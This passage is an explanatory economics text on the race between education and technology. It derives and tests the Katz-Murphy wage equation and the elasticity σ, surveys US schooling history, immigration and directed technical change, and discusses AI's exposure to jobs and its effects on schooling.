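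Actual use is also far below what is technically possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94 per cent of tasks but found enough use of Claude to cover only 33 per cent. AI could in theory speed up authorising drug refills, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits and the need for a person to check the work may explain such gaps, which would fit Frey and Osborne's claim about costly mistakes. The theoretical scores had no correlation with the BLS's projections of job growth to 2034. Anthropic's measure of actual use had a slight negative correlation, with projected growth about 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional coverage.

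Frey also raised the possibility of offshoring in his SuperDataScience interview. An accountant in New York earns many times as much as one in Manila. If AI narrows the difference in what they can produce, companies may move the work to Manila. The New York accountant would lose work just as if it had been automated, although a person would still be doing it.

### New industries in *How Progress Ends*

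Frey's 2025 book, *How Progress Ends*, is about why countries keep innovating or stop. As he explained in the interview, it distinguishes discovering new technologies from producing existing ones cheaply on a large scale. Decentralised economies are better at discovery because an inventor turned down by one investor can try another. The Soviet Union grew quickly for decades by scaling up heavy industry, but was poorly equipped for the computer revolution.

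Frey applies the same distinction to AI. If people had only automated existing work since 1800, he argues, they would have cheap textiles and productive farms but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. He therefore expects only a short-term gain in productivity and few new jobs if companies use AI mainly to do existing work with fewer people. A larger gain would require new industries on the scale of car manufacturing, and he worries that new companies now create fewer jobs than they once did. Like the 2013 equation, exposure scores leave out work that doesn't exist yet.

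## The wage equation behind the race

Pay depends partly on what machines can do and partly on how many people can do the work. The race model puts the supply of workers and employers' demand for them into one equation. For simplicity, it treats the economy as a single producer that uses two kinds of labour, college and high school, to make one product.

### Deriving the equation

Autor and colleagues begin with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

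Q = [α(a·L_S)^ρ + (1 − α)(b·L_U)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Q is total output.
- L_S is college labour ("skilled") and L_U is high school labour ("unskilled"). In Frey and Osborne's equation, L_S meant susceptible labour, which is something else.
- a and b are the productivity of each kind of labour.
- α is the share of work activities that goes to college labour.
- ρ sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

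In Frey and Osborne's equation, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between susceptible and non-susceptible labour is always 1. A CES function allows other values, so economists can try to estimate σ from wage data.

The wage equation follows in three steps:

1. Competing employers pay each group its marginal product. This gives w_S = α·a^ρ·L_S^(ρ−1)·Q^(1−ρ) for college labour and w_U = (1 − α)·b^ρ·L_U^(ρ−1)·Q^(1−ρ) for high school labour.
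2. Dividing one wage by the other cancels Q and leaves w_S/w_U = [α/(1 − α)]·(a/b)^ρ·(L_S/L_U)^(ρ−1).
3. Taking logs, writing ρ in terms of σ and collecting the technology terms into a single term, D, gives the wage equation.

ln(w_S/w_U) = (1/σ)[D − ln(L_S/L_U)]

where D = σ·ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1)·ln(a/b)

Because Q cancels, technology that makes both groups more productive in the same proportion has no effect on the premium.

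### What the terms mean

The left side is the college wage premium in logs, and ln(L_S/L_U) is the log of relative supply. D is relative demand, measured in the same units as log relative supply, so a rise of 0.10 in D exactly offsets an equal rise in that term.

The elasticity σ determines how much the premium falls when the supply of graduates grows. Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, explain that a larger supply of educated workers raises the output of the activities that use them most, which lowers their relative pay. If employers can easily give graduates work that high school workers used to do, σ is high and the premium falls only a little. σ is also higher if customers readily switch to goods and services that graduates produce.

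Skill-biased technological change can raise D in two ways. If employers move work activities from high school to college labour, α rises, which increases demand for graduates whatever the value of σ. If graduates become more productive relative to other workers, a/b rises, and the effect on D depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

When σ is above 1, the two groups are gross substitutes. More productive graduates make college work cheaper, and employers use so much more of it that graduates' relative pay rises. The groups are gross complements when σ is below 1. Employers then need fewer graduates alongside each high school worker, so graduates' relative pay falls despite their higher productivity. *Discussion of “Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium”* (Autor, 2017) defines the terms this way. A footnote in the 2020 working paper mistakenly describes workers with σ above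 1 as gross complements.

Measuring L_S and L_U also requires dividing workers who started college but didn't finish between the two groups. Autor and colleagues split them evenly, but Katz and Murphy estimated the split from how closely their wages followed those of college and high school graduates. They counted one such worker as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69 of a high school graduate. By the same method, they counted a high school dropout as 0.93 of a high school graduate and −0.05 of a college graduate. The negative number is just a result of the regression and has no practical meaning.

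The way workers with some college are split between the college and high school groups can change measured relative supply. Suppose an economy has 500 college graduates and 500 high school graduates, all equally productive, and 100 people with some college join the workforce. With an even split, relative supply stays at 550/550, or 1. With Katz and Murphy's weights, it falls to 529/569, or 0.93.

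### When the premium rises

Comparing two dates turns the wage equation into a statement about growth:

change in premium = (1/σ) × (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply)

The premium therefore rises when relative demand outgrows relative supply and is steady when they grow equally fast. The value of σ affects only the size of the change, not its direction.

Suppose demand and supply both grow by 0.30 a decade, so the premium is steady. If supply growth slows to 0.20 and demand growth doesn't change, the premium rises by 0.10/σ, or about 6 log points a decade with σ at 1.62. The premium rises because supply now grows more slowly than demand, even though the number of graduates is still growing quickly and technology is changing no faster than before.

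### Estimating σ and demand

Economists cannot solve the equation for both σ and D without a further assumption. Katz and Murphy assumed that demand followed a linear trend. But the supply of college graduates grew unevenly, fastest in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when it rose sharply. Under the linear-trend assumption, economists can estimate σ from the size of these swings.

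For the 25 years from 1963 to 1987, Katz and Murphy estimated

ln(w_S/w_U) = −0.709·ln(L_S/L_U) + 0.033·time + constant

with time in years. The coefficient on supply is −1/σ, so σ is 1/0.709, or about 1.41. The time trend is demand growth divided by σ, which makes demand growth about 4.7 per cent a year. Katz and Murphy give a figure of about 4.5 per cent, from a simpler calculation. Relative supply grew at that rate while the premium had almost no trend, so demand must have grown about as fast as supply.

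The estimate of σ is imprecise. Two standard errors either side of 0.709 give a range for σ of about 1 to 2.4. The equation explained about half the variation in the premium and fitted worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s.

Autor and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to 1914–2017. Their data are annual only from 1963. The earlier data cover just four years, 1914, 1939, 1949 and 1959, and the 1914 wage figure comes from a census of Iowa. They estimated a coefficient of −0.619, so σ is about 1.62 and a 10 per cent increase in relative supply lowers the premium by about 6 per cent.

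The 6 per cent is a fall in the ratio of college pay to high school pay. In their data, the log premium in 2017 was 0.674, which means college pay was 96 per cent higher than high school pay. With 10 per cent more relative supply, the log premium would have been 0.615, or 85 per cent higher pay.

### Splitting the rise after 1979

Autor and colleagues used their σ to ask why the premium began to rise after decades of falling. It fell by 0.022 a decade between 1939 and 1979, while relative supply grew by 0.31 a decade. It then rose by 0.072 a decade between 1979 and 2017, while growth in relative supply slowed to 0.213 a decade.

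Rearranging the growth equation gives demand growth as supply growth plus σ times the change in the premium:

- 1939–1979: 0.31 + 1.62 × (−0.022) = 0.274 a decade
- 1979–2017: 0.213 + 1.62 × 0.072 = 0.330 a decade

The premium went from falling by 0.022 a decade to rising by 0.072, a swing of 0.094. Slower supply growth contributed (0.31 − 0.213)/1.62 = 0.060 of this, and faster demand growth contributed (0.330 − 0.274)/1.62 = 0.035. These are shares of 64 and 37 per cent, while Autor and colleagues report 62 and 38 per cent. The difference is due to rounding, since the figure of 0.307 in their appendix for supply growth in the earlier period reproduces their shares.

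The table repeats the calculation with 0.307 and two higher values of σ.

| | σ = 1.62 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth per decade, 1939–1979 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Demand growth per decade, 1979–2017 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of the swing due to slower supply growth | 62% | 40% | 25% |
| Share due to faster demand growth | 38% | 60% | 75% |

If σ is 2.5, demand becomes the main cause of the swing in the premium, even though the data on wages and worker numbers are the same. Supply growth happened to slow by 0.094 a decade, the same amount as the swing, so the share due to supply is 1/σ, or 40 percent.

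The choice of σ also affects the estimate of what more schooling could have achieved. The premium rose by 27 log points between 1979 and 2017. If supply had kept growing at its earlier rate and demand had followed the same path, the premium would have risen by about 5 log points with σ at 1.62, or about 13 with σ at 2.5.

Autor and colleagues say that most published estimates of σ are between 1 and 2.5. But Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024), in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, combined the results of many studies and found evidence of two biases in the estimates of 1/σ. Publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely to be published than others, made 1/σ look too large. Attenuation bias, which typically comes from errors in measuring supply, made it look too small. Publication bias was stronger. After correcting for both, they put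 the mean σ at 4, with a lower bound of 2.

An earlier draft by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used 729 estimates from 76 studies and put σ in the United States between 0.6 and 0.9. If σ were 0.8, slower supply growth would explain 125 per cent of the swing, so demand growth would have slowed after 1979. The later article deserves more weight because it went through peer review, but the estimate rose from below 1 to 4 between versions of the same project, which suggests that economists do not know σ well.

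There is another reason to doubt a low σ. Suppose all the growth in demand came from graduates becoming more productive relative to other workers, with α unchanged. If σ is 1.62, demand growth of 3.3 per cent a year requires a/b to grow by 3.3/0.62, or about 5.3 per cent a year. A graduate's relative productivity would then have risen more than sevenfold over the 38 years from 1979, which is hard to believe. If σ is 2.5, it would have risen by a factor of about 2.7. Either σ is higher than 1.62, or much of the change came from employers moving work from one group to the other, which appears in the equation as an unexplained rise in α.

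### Separate age groups

The basic model has one college premium for workers of all ages, but the premium has changed much more for young workers than for older ones. Katz and Murphy found that in 1969, college graduates in their first five years of work earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates with the same experience. The ratio fell to 1.44 in 1979 and rose to 1.82 in 1987.

David Card and Thomas Lemieux (2001) explained this kind of difference by dropping the assumption that young and old graduates are interchangeable. A company that needs a senior engineer can't always hire two recent graduates instead. Their version keeps the race between college and high school labour, but each kind of labour is itself a CES combination of age groups. The premium for age group j becomes

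premium_j = (1/σ)[D − ln(L_S/L_U)] − (1/σ_A)[ln(L_Sj/L_Uj) − ln(L_S/L_U)] + constant_j

The first part is the basic equation. The second part compares relative supply in the age group with relative supply in the whole workforce. σ_A is the elasticity of substitution between age groups. The constant allows for a premium that is normally higher at some ages than at others. If workers of different ages were perfect substitutes, 1/σ_A would be zero and the second part would disappear.

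For example, if σ_A is 5 and relative supply among people in their late twenties falls by 0.25 compared with the workforce as a whole, their premium rises by 0.25/5, or 5 log points, compared with the overall premium. Card and Lemieux used this mechanism to explain why the college premium had risen more for younger men than older men in the United States, Britain and Canada. Growth in educational attainment had slowed in all three countries, beginning with people born in the early 1950s.

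Goos (2007) tested the same idea using Britain's rapid university expansion between 1988 and 1994, and found that the larger supply of young graduates lowered the graduate premium for the country's youngest workers. Because policy drove the expansion, this is a better test than an ordinary rise in student numbers, which might itself be a response to higher graduate pay.

Comparing age groups also helps because economists can't observe demand. If new technology affects workers of every age equally, D is the same for all of them in a given year, and the comparison removes it from the calculation. Economists can then estimate σ_A without assuming that demand follows a straight line. But technology may not affect all ages equally, since young graduates may learn new software faster. The comparison also doesn't provide σ, which economists still have to estimate from changes in the whole workforce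 over time.

### Can the data identify σ?

For any value of σ, some path of demand makes the wage equation fit the data perfectly. Katz and Murphy show this with values of 0.5, 1.41 and 4. With a low σ, demand grows fairly steadily. With a higher σ, demand growth slows in the 1970s and accelerates greatly in the 1980s. Wage and supply data alone can't show which path is right, so the estimate of σ depends on the assumed shape of demand.

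Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of estimates based on 25 annual observations that were not independent. A year with a high premium usually follows another, so the data contain less information than 25 independent observations would. They therefore also measured demand without assuming a value of σ, using the growth of industries and occupations that employ many graduates. This measure rose by 10.2 per cent between 1971 and 1979 and by 9.9 per cent between 1979 and 1987. Such steady growth fits a low σ better than a high one. But they thought the measure overstated demand growth in the 1970s and understated it in the 1980s, which weakens the support for a low σ.

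Autor tested this more directly by re-estimating the equation over different periods. His estimate of σ was 1.59 for 1963–1992, close to Katz and Murphy's result, but 3.31 for 1963–2012. The longer series should give a more reliable estimate if demand follows a straight line, so either σ changed or that assumption was wrong. The equation still explained 94 per cent of the variation in the premium over the longer period, which shows that a good fit proves little when both supply and the premium have strong trends.

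Economists usually respond by letting the demand trend bend. Autor and colleagues allow its slope to change in 1959 and 1992. Their estimate of σ stays between about 1.5 and 1.7 across four versions of the equation, but all four allow demand growth to slow after 1992. Autor calls a similar fix, a curved trend, "simple reverse engineering" because economists added it to match the data, without a theoretical reason. Katz (2025) finds in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that even with the bend, the model predicts too high a premium in the 2020s.

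Autor defends the model by pointing out that the demand implied by σ = 1.59 follows an almost straight line from 1963 to 1992, even though the premium rose, fell and rose again over those years. He says nothing in the method guarantees this, which is only partly true because the regression chooses the σ that brings demand as close as possible to a straight line. But adjusting one parameter can straighten three decades of data only to a limited extent, so the result suggests that supply explains most of the premium's swings before 1992.

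Another weakness is that the regression takes supply as given. When graduates' pay rises, more young people may go to college, so supply partly responds to demand. If supply tends to be high when demand is high, the regression understates how much extra supply lowers the premium, and the estimate of σ is too high. This bias is opposite in direction to the publication bias that Havranek and colleagues found.

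Timing reduces the problem because supply in any one year depends mainly on earlier decisions. Someone who enrols because of high graduate pay won't finish for several years, and most of the workforce left education long ago. But measures of supply also depend on how much people work, which can respond to pay immediately, and a change in demand that lasts for decades gives enrolment plenty of time to respond.

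Inferred demand also includes the effects of unions and minimum wages, so Goldin and Katz add institutions to their supply and demand framework, mainly to explain the 1940s and the late 1970s.

### Evidence from outside the wage series

Since the equation can't confirm that technology is behind the demand trend, its defenders rely on other evidence, including where the demand came from. If it had come from consumers spending more on services such as healthcare, or from imports replacing factory goods, employment would have moved from some industries to others. Katz and Murphy found that such shifts between industries and occupations explained only about a third of the demand growth implied by wages and supply. The rest took place within detailed sectors.

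They also estimated the effect of trade in manufactured goods. Even when they assumed that imports displaced only production workers, they found that trade during the large US deficits of 1979–1985 lowered the demand for male high school dropouts by just 1.5 per cent and raised it for male college graduates by 1.5 per cent. These effects are small compared with the growth in the supply of graduates.

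Individual industries and firms increased their share of educated workers even as graduates became more expensive. Employers would normally respond to a rising premium by using fewer graduates for a given amount of work, so something must have made graduates more useful to them. Technology is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Katz and Murphy note that a company's share of graduates also rises when it sends its less skilled work abroad, even if it stays in the same industry.

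Studies of particular technologies can separate these explanations. Autor and colleagues cite case studies of a large bank and of valve manufacturers in which new technology increased the demand for more-educated workers. But companies choose when to adopt a technology, and early adopters may have been planning to hire graduates anyway.

The Norwegian broadband study Autor and colleagues cite largely avoids this problem. A public programme with limited funding brought broadband to some parts of Norway earlier than others, so companies' access depended partly on their location. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, found that broadband improved the productivity and job prospects of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. Autor and colleagues also cite a British study in which tax incentives for buying information technology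 shifted employment towards college workers.

These studies are stronger evidence of skill bias than any time trend, because they compare similar companies with different access to a technology. But they can't provide the missing σ. A Norwegian company that gets broadband can recruit graduates from other employers without much effect on the national wage, but if every company wants more graduates at once, they can't all recruit from each other, and graduates' pay has to rise by an amount that depends on σ. Attributing 62 per cent of the post-1979 swing to supply and 38 per cent to demand therefore still depends on a σ estimated from 59 observations of one country.

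## What decides whether education keeps pace

In the race model, the college wage premium rises unless the supply of graduates grows as fast as the demand for them. Their relative supply grows when the people joining the workforce are more educated than the people leaving it. It grows slowly because most workers stay in the workforce from one year to the next.

### The arithmetic of replacement

In an illustrative workforce of 1,000 people, 400 are graduates. Each year 25 people leave and 25 join. If 35 per cent of the leavers and half of the entrants are graduates, the workforce loses 8.75 graduates and gains 12.5 in the first year. It ends that year with 403.75 graduates and 596.25 other workers, so the relative supply of graduates has grown by about 1.6 per cent.

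Goldin and Katz estimate that the actual US figure for 1990–2005 was similar, at 1.65 per cent a year. But the data that Autor and colleagues use imply that demand grew by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1979 and 2017, with σ at 1.62. To match that, the imaginary workforce would need a net gain of 7.9 graduates a year, so about two thirds of its entrants would have to be graduates. A higher σ implies faster demand growth, which would raise the required share to 72 per cent of entrants at a σ of 2.5 and 83 per cent at 4, although each point of shortfall would then affect pay less.

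Reaching the target once isn't enough. If half of all entrants continue to be graduates, the people leaving the workforce gradually become as educated as those entering it. After 40 years the whole workforce has turned over, half of it has a degree, and relative supply stops growing. To keep up with 3.3 per cent demand growth for those 40 years, the graduate share of the workforce would have to reach 71 per cent, so graduates would have to make up an average of 71 per cent of entrants over the period.

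Keeping pace also gets harder as graduates become more common. Raising the graduate share of workers by one percentage point increases the relative supply of graduates by about 11 per cent when the share is 10 per cent, but by only about 4 per cent when it is 40 per cent.

Large generations help education keep pace when they enter the workforce. If 35 people joined the imaginary workforce each year instead of 25, with the same mix of education, relative supply would grow by 2.0 per cent instead of 1.6. Katz links the fast growth in relative supply in the 1970s to the arrival of the baby boomers.

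### The high school movement

For much of the twentieth century, the United States kept the supply of educated workers growing by opening one level of schooling after another to most young people, starting with high school. Between 1910 and 1940, secondary school enrolment rose from 18 to 71 per cent of the age group and graduation from 9 to 51 per cent (Goldin and Katz, 2011, *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*). In Britain in the late 1930s, only about 4 per cent of 17-year-olds were in school.

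Teenagers had a strong financial reason to enrol in high school. Goldin reports in *The Human Capital Century* (Education Next) that in 1915 another year of high school added more than 12 per cent to a young man's earnings, almost double the return in 1955. Farmers gained as much as other workers. Goldin and Katz explain in *The Legacy of U.S. Educational Leadership* that employers in the newer factories wanted production workers who could read manuals and blueprints, solve algebraic formulae and understand some chemistry and electricity.

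High returns gave families a reason to want high schools, and Goldin and Katz give local public funding much of the credit for their spread. Suppose 40 per cent of a state's voters want to pay for high schools. A statewide vote would fail, but if each town decided for itself, the towns where supporters were in the majority could go ahead. The United States had almost 130,000 school districts in 1932, about a fifth of which had a high school. In the 1920s, the federal government provided less than 0.5 per cent of school revenue.

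The schools were also free and open to girls as well as boys. They gave pupils who had done badly earlier another chance, whereas many European systems selected a small group by an examination at around age 11. The American curriculum was academic but practical, and general enough to help people who later moved to another state or changed occupation, while an apprenticeship prepared a young person for one trade.

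Differences among US states offer some support for this account. In 1920, their high school graduation rates ranged from 7 to 40 per cent. Rates were higher in states with more taxable wealth, a more equal distribution of income and fewer manufacturing jobs. Factory jobs gave teenagers a reason to leave school, and the Middle Atlantic states caught up with other regions only when the Depression eliminated those jobs.

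Acemoglu and Autor object that a list of features doesn't explain why Americans chose them and Europeans didn't. They suspect the answer is political, because ordinary Americans resisted the plans of elites more successfully. The features can't explain the timing either, since Goldin finds that almost all of them were in place before the Civil War. Growing demand for educated workers better explains why the expansion took off around 1910.

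In an earlier version of their study, Goldin and Katz (2003) estimated that stricter school attendance and child labour laws accounted for at most 5 per cent of the rise in high school enrolment. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens (2012), in *Do Schooling Laws Matter?*, found that attendance laws did raise men's schooling and wages in this period. Both findings can be true, because the laws could have kept some teenagers in school even if most of the increase would have happened without them.

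### Mass college and the slowdown

Goldin and Katz (1998) point out in *The Shaping of Higher Education* that the new high schools produced many more potential college students, including some from less privileged families. Even so, only 7 per cent of young adults had a degree in 1940, up from 3 per cent in 1910, according to the Bush Center's *Raising up the world’s best educated workforce through postsecondary education*.

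Public money then paid for a much larger expansion. The federal government subsidised the education of more than two million veterans, states built public universities, and cities opened two-year community colleges. Macmillan's *The Democratization of Higher Education* reports that enrolment more than doubled between 1940 and 1960 and more than 40 per cent of young Americans attended college by the mid-1960s.

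Katz measures the overall expansion of education by average years of schooling at age 30. Americans born in 1876 had 7.3 years and those born in 1951 had 13.2, an increase of nearly 0.8 years per decade. The 1993 cohort had only 1.13 years more than the 1951 cohort, an increase of 0.27 years per decade. Average schooling grew almost not at all between the 1951 and 1966 cohorts.

This slowdown reached the workforce gradually, as less educated generations retired. In 1981, 30-year-olds had nearly three years more schooling than people turning 65, assuming schooling grew steadily between the cohorts born in 1876 and 1951. In 2016, the 1951 cohort turned 65, and the youngest workers had only about a year more schooling than they did. Replacing retirees with young workers now raises the workforce's education much less.

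### Enrolment, cost and completion

Education would tend to catch up with technology if a higher premium drew enough extra people into college. The timing of the slowdown suggests that young people respond to the premium. The cohorts born between 1951 and 1966 reached college age between 1969 and 1984. The premium fell during much of that period, and the end of the Vietnam draft removed a reason for men to stay in college. Attainment began to rise again among later cohorts, who left high school after the premium had started to grow.

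The response was weak, however. The premium rose steeply after 1979, yet schooling grew only about a third as fast as it had before the 1951 cohort. Students also respond with a delay. In "cobweb" models, they choose a subject because it pays well now, then graduate together several years later and push its pay down, which discourages the next group. This can cause large swings in one profession, but the effect on graduates as a whole is smaller because each year's entrants are a small part of the workforce.

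Cost is one reason people don't enrol. In 1982, the US government ended a Social Security benefit that had helped the children of dead, disabled or retired workers through college. In *Does Aid Matter?*, Susan Dynarski (2003) compared young people whose fathers had died with other young people, both before and after the change. She estimated that each $1,000 of grant aid raised college attendance by about four percentage points. The students didn't choose when the benefit ended, so this is better evidence than a comparison of people with and without grants.

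Many students who enrol in college don't finish. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Declined?*, John Bound, Michael Lovenheim and Sarah Turner (2010) compared the high school classes of 1972 and 1992 and found that the share of college entrants who earned a degree within eight years fell from 50.5 to 45.9 per cent. In the usual measure of relative supply, a student who drops out adds only half as much as one who graduates.

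### What the new places were worth

Where the additional students went to college also matters. *Changes in the College Mobility Pipeline Since 1900* (Bleemer and Quincy, 2025) measured the wage gap between men who completed at least a year of college and those who stopped at high school. Early in the twentieth century, the gap was about the same for men from poorer and richer families. For recent generations, it is half as large for men from the poorest third of families as for those from the richest third.

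Bleemer and Quincy attribute about a quarter of this change to the decline of public universities that focus on teaching, where many poorer students enrol. In the 1960s these universities resembled research universities on measures such as spending per student, but they have since fallen behind.

Another quarter came from a shift to community and for-profit colleges. After 1980, poorer students became 20 percentage points more likely than richer ones to start at a community college. By 2005, for-profit colleges had grown to enroll a fifth of the poorest third of students, but new regulations later shrank the sector. A further quarter came from richer students moving from the humanities into computer science.

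Bleemer and Quincy found little sign of one alternative explanation, that colleges began admitting weaker students from poorer families. High school test scores have predicted who goes to college in much the same way across income groups since the mid-1960s. Bleemer and Quincy's estimates of what each college adds to wages depend on adjusting for differences between students, but the two cite evidence that 70 to 80 per cent of the variation between colleges is causal.

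The race model does not capture this change because it gives roughly equal weight to a year of work by any college graduates with the same experience, whichever college they attended. If 100 new graduates learn only half as much as earlier ones did, official figures still show 100 graduates, but employers have gained the equivalent of about 50 earlier ones. Sending more students to badly funded colleges can therefore raise measured supply much more than it raises the supply of skill.

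### Immigration and retraining

Immigration and adult education can change the workforce before a new generation enters it. In the imaginary workforce of 1,000, closing the gap between 1.6 and 3.3 per cent growth would take about seven extra immigrant graduates a year, or only about four workers completing degrees in mid-career. Fewer mid-career graduates are needed because each one also reduces the number of non-graduates. In an actual workforce of 170 million, that is roughly 1.2 million immigrants or 700,000 adult students a year.

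Immigration has had a smaller effect on relative supply than its size suggests, because it has added workers at both ends of the education range. In 2005, 17 per cent of foreign-born workers in the United States had less than nine years of schooling, compared with under 1 per cent of native-born workers. But immigrants were about as likely as native-born workers to have a four-year degree, and more likely to have an advanced degree.

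Goldin and Katz estimate that immigration caused 14 per cent of the slowdown in relative supply growth after 1980, and about a tenth of the rise in the premium between 1980 and 2005. The slowdown in schooling among US-born Americans mattered nine times as much. These figures assume that employers treat immigrants and US-born workers with the same education as interchangeable, an assumption that may slightly overstate the effect of immigration on pay.

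The strongest evidence on adult training comes from trials of sector-based programmes, which prepare people for jobs in a particular industry, such as information technology or healthcare. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg (2022) reviewed several trials that randomly assigned low-wage applicants to a programme or a comparison group. Participants' earnings rose by roughly 10 to 40 per cent after training, mainly because they got better-paid jobs, not because more of them found work.

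These are large effects for short courses, but the programmes screened applicants, so the results may not apply to everyone who needs training. A much larger programme might also train more people than the chosen industries could hire. Some participants may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

Short courses don't change relative supply in the race model, because a trainee with a high school diploma still counts as a high school worker. If a tenth of high school workers raised their pay by 20 per cent through training, the group's average pay would rise by about 2 per cent and the premium would fall. An economist using the wage equation would conclude that demand for graduates had weakened.

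### Directed technical change

In the arithmetic so far, demand for graduates grows independently of supply. Daron Acemoglu challenged this assumption in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998). Companies develop technologies that they expect to sell, and a tool designed for graduates has more potential users when there are more graduates. A larger supply of graduates can therefore lead companies to invent more technology that raises demand for graduates. Economists call this directed technical change.

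Acemoglu's later work includes a simple version that fits into the wage equation. In that equation, a/b is the productivity of graduates relative to other workers:

1. The premium equals [(σ − 1)/σ]·ln(a/b) − (1/σ)·ln(L_S/L_U), plus a constant.
2. Inventors work on whichever kind of technology is more profitable until the two are equally profitable. This makes ln(a/b) equal to (σ − 1)·ln(L_S/L_U), plus a constant.
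3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a long-run premium of (σ − 2)·ln(L_S/L_U), plus a constant.

A larger supply of graduates always lowers the premium at first. If σ is below 2, new technology reverses only part of the fall. If σ is above 2, the premium eventually rises above its original level. The table shows the effect of increasing relative supply by 10 log points.

| σ | Immediate change in the premium | Change after technology adjusts |
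|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | −6.2 log points | −3.8 log points |
| 2.5 | −4.0 log points | +5.0 log points |
| 4 | −2.5 log points | +20.0 log points |

The last figure is implausibly large, so either σ is lower than 4 or this version of the model exaggerates how strongly inventors respond. This version assumes that both kinds of technology are equally easy to develop, and that inventors respond only to the number of workers in one economy. Software companies sell to many countries, so one country's graduates may have little influence on what those companies make.

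The high school movement offers a rough test. The relative supply of high school graduates grew by 58 log points more in 1910–1930 than in 1890–1910. Goldin and Katz's figures imply that relative demand also accelerated, but far less, by about 16 log points. With their σ of 1.64, the simple version predicts an eventual acceleration in demand of about 24 log points. The prediction has the right direction and its size is not far off, but electrification might have raised demand anyway.

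The college figures are less clear. Relative supply grew by 5 per cent a year in the 1970s, and estimated demand growth then rose from 3.8 per cent a year in that decade to 5.0 per cent in the 1980s. Acemoglu's theory predicts this order. But Goldin and Katz suspect that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage inflated the estimate for the 1980s, and demand growth fell to 3.0 per cent in the 1990s.

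### Teaching skills that machines lack

Frey and Osborne thought workers could win the race only by learning skills that machines lack. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, explains how schools might instead teach skills that machines have. AI may be most useful for teaching structured skills with answers that are easy to check, such as basic programming, and it may also replace those same skills at work.

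In his model, a planner divides pupils' time between an automatable skill, A, and a less automatable one, B. A "naive" planner sees that AI makes A easier to teach but values both skills at their old wages. An "informed" planner knows what they will pay in future. Peterson proves that the gap between the two planners' choices grows as AI spreads. The proof relies on these main assumptions:

- Each extra hour spent on a skill adds less than the hour before, and both planners always teach some of each skill.
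- AI improves the teaching of A more than the teaching of B.
- AI lowers the wage for A and doesn't lower the wage for B.
- The fall in A's wage matters more than the improvement in teaching it.
- Pupils are identical, and the planners take the path of wages as given, whatever pupils learn.

In an invented example, pupils' ability in each of two skills, A and B, is the square root of the share of time they spend on it, and both skills initially pay 1 per unit. Their total pay is highest if they divide their time equally. AI then makes the teaching of A 50 per cent more productive but halves the wage for that skill.

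| School's response | Time spent on A | Pupils' later pay |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | 69% | 1.18 |
| No change | 50% | 1.24 |
| Informed planner | 36% | 1.25 |

The naive planner's pupils earn about 6 per cent less than the informed planner's, and less than they would have if the school had ignored AI. If A's wage had fallen only to 0.8, the best share of time for A would have been 59 per cent. Schools would then have been right to teach more of A, the automatable skill, though the naive planner would still have given it too much time. Whether schools should teach more or less of A therefore depends on the fourth assumption.

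Peterson's evidence for the link between teaching and automation is thin. He asked 20 educators, recruited for convenience, how much AI would help to teach various skills. He compared their answers for 90 skills with language models' ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The two were moderately correlated (0.377 on a scale from −1 to 1). Both the answers and the ranking are expectations rather than measurements of what pupils learn or what employers pay. Peterson describes the results as suggestive.

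The assumption about teaching is also uncertain. Peterson cites trials in which AI tutors produced large gains, but also studies in which students who relied on AI did worse once they lost access to it. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) notes that radio, television, "teaching machines" and computers all failed to transform schools as their promoters had expected. If AI also falls short, a naive planner has less reason to move towards A.

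Even an informed planner would need to forecast much further ahead than Frey and Osborne tried to. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 65 in 2086. Frey and Osborne expected persuasion to protect jobs, but this looked doubtful within 13 years. The high schools of 1910–1940 dealt with this uncertainty by teaching general subjects that people could use in many occupations. That approach may still be safer than training for particular jobs, but AI can now do much of the reading, writing and mathematics that made it valuable.

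## The record of the race up to 2000

The relative pay of educated workers shows whether their supply has kept pace with demand, and economists have traced it in the United States back to the 1820s. The first representative American source to record both schooling and earnings is the Iowa state census of 1915, so for earlier years economists compare the pay of clerks, whose work usually called for more schooling, with that of production workers.

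### Clerks and production workers before 1914

In the nineteenth century, US Army forts hired civilian clerks, artisans and labourers and recorded their wages. Katz and Margo (2014) turned these records into wage series for 1820 to 1880 in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*.

| Period | Clerks' pay as a multiple of labourers' | Artisans' pay as a multiple of labourers' |
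|---|---|---|
| 1821–1830 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 1831–1840 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| 1841–1850 | 2.09 | 1.75 |
| 1851–1860 | 2.09 | 1.79 |
| 1866–1870 | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| 1871–1880 | 2.24 | 1.95 |

Clerks earned slightly less than artisans in the 1820s but 15 per cent more by the 1870s. White-collar workers, who include clerks, managers and professionals, grew from 6.9 per cent of the labour force in 1850 to 11.6 per cent in 1880. Their pay and numbers both rose relative to those of labourers, so demand for them must have grown faster than supply.

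The rise was uneven. Clerks' relative pay had reached 2.09 by the 1840s, fell after the Civil War and passed its earlier level only in the 1870s. The wage series cover only free white men of typical skill, and Katz and Margo could not check the clerks' wages against other sources as thoroughly as they could the labourers'.

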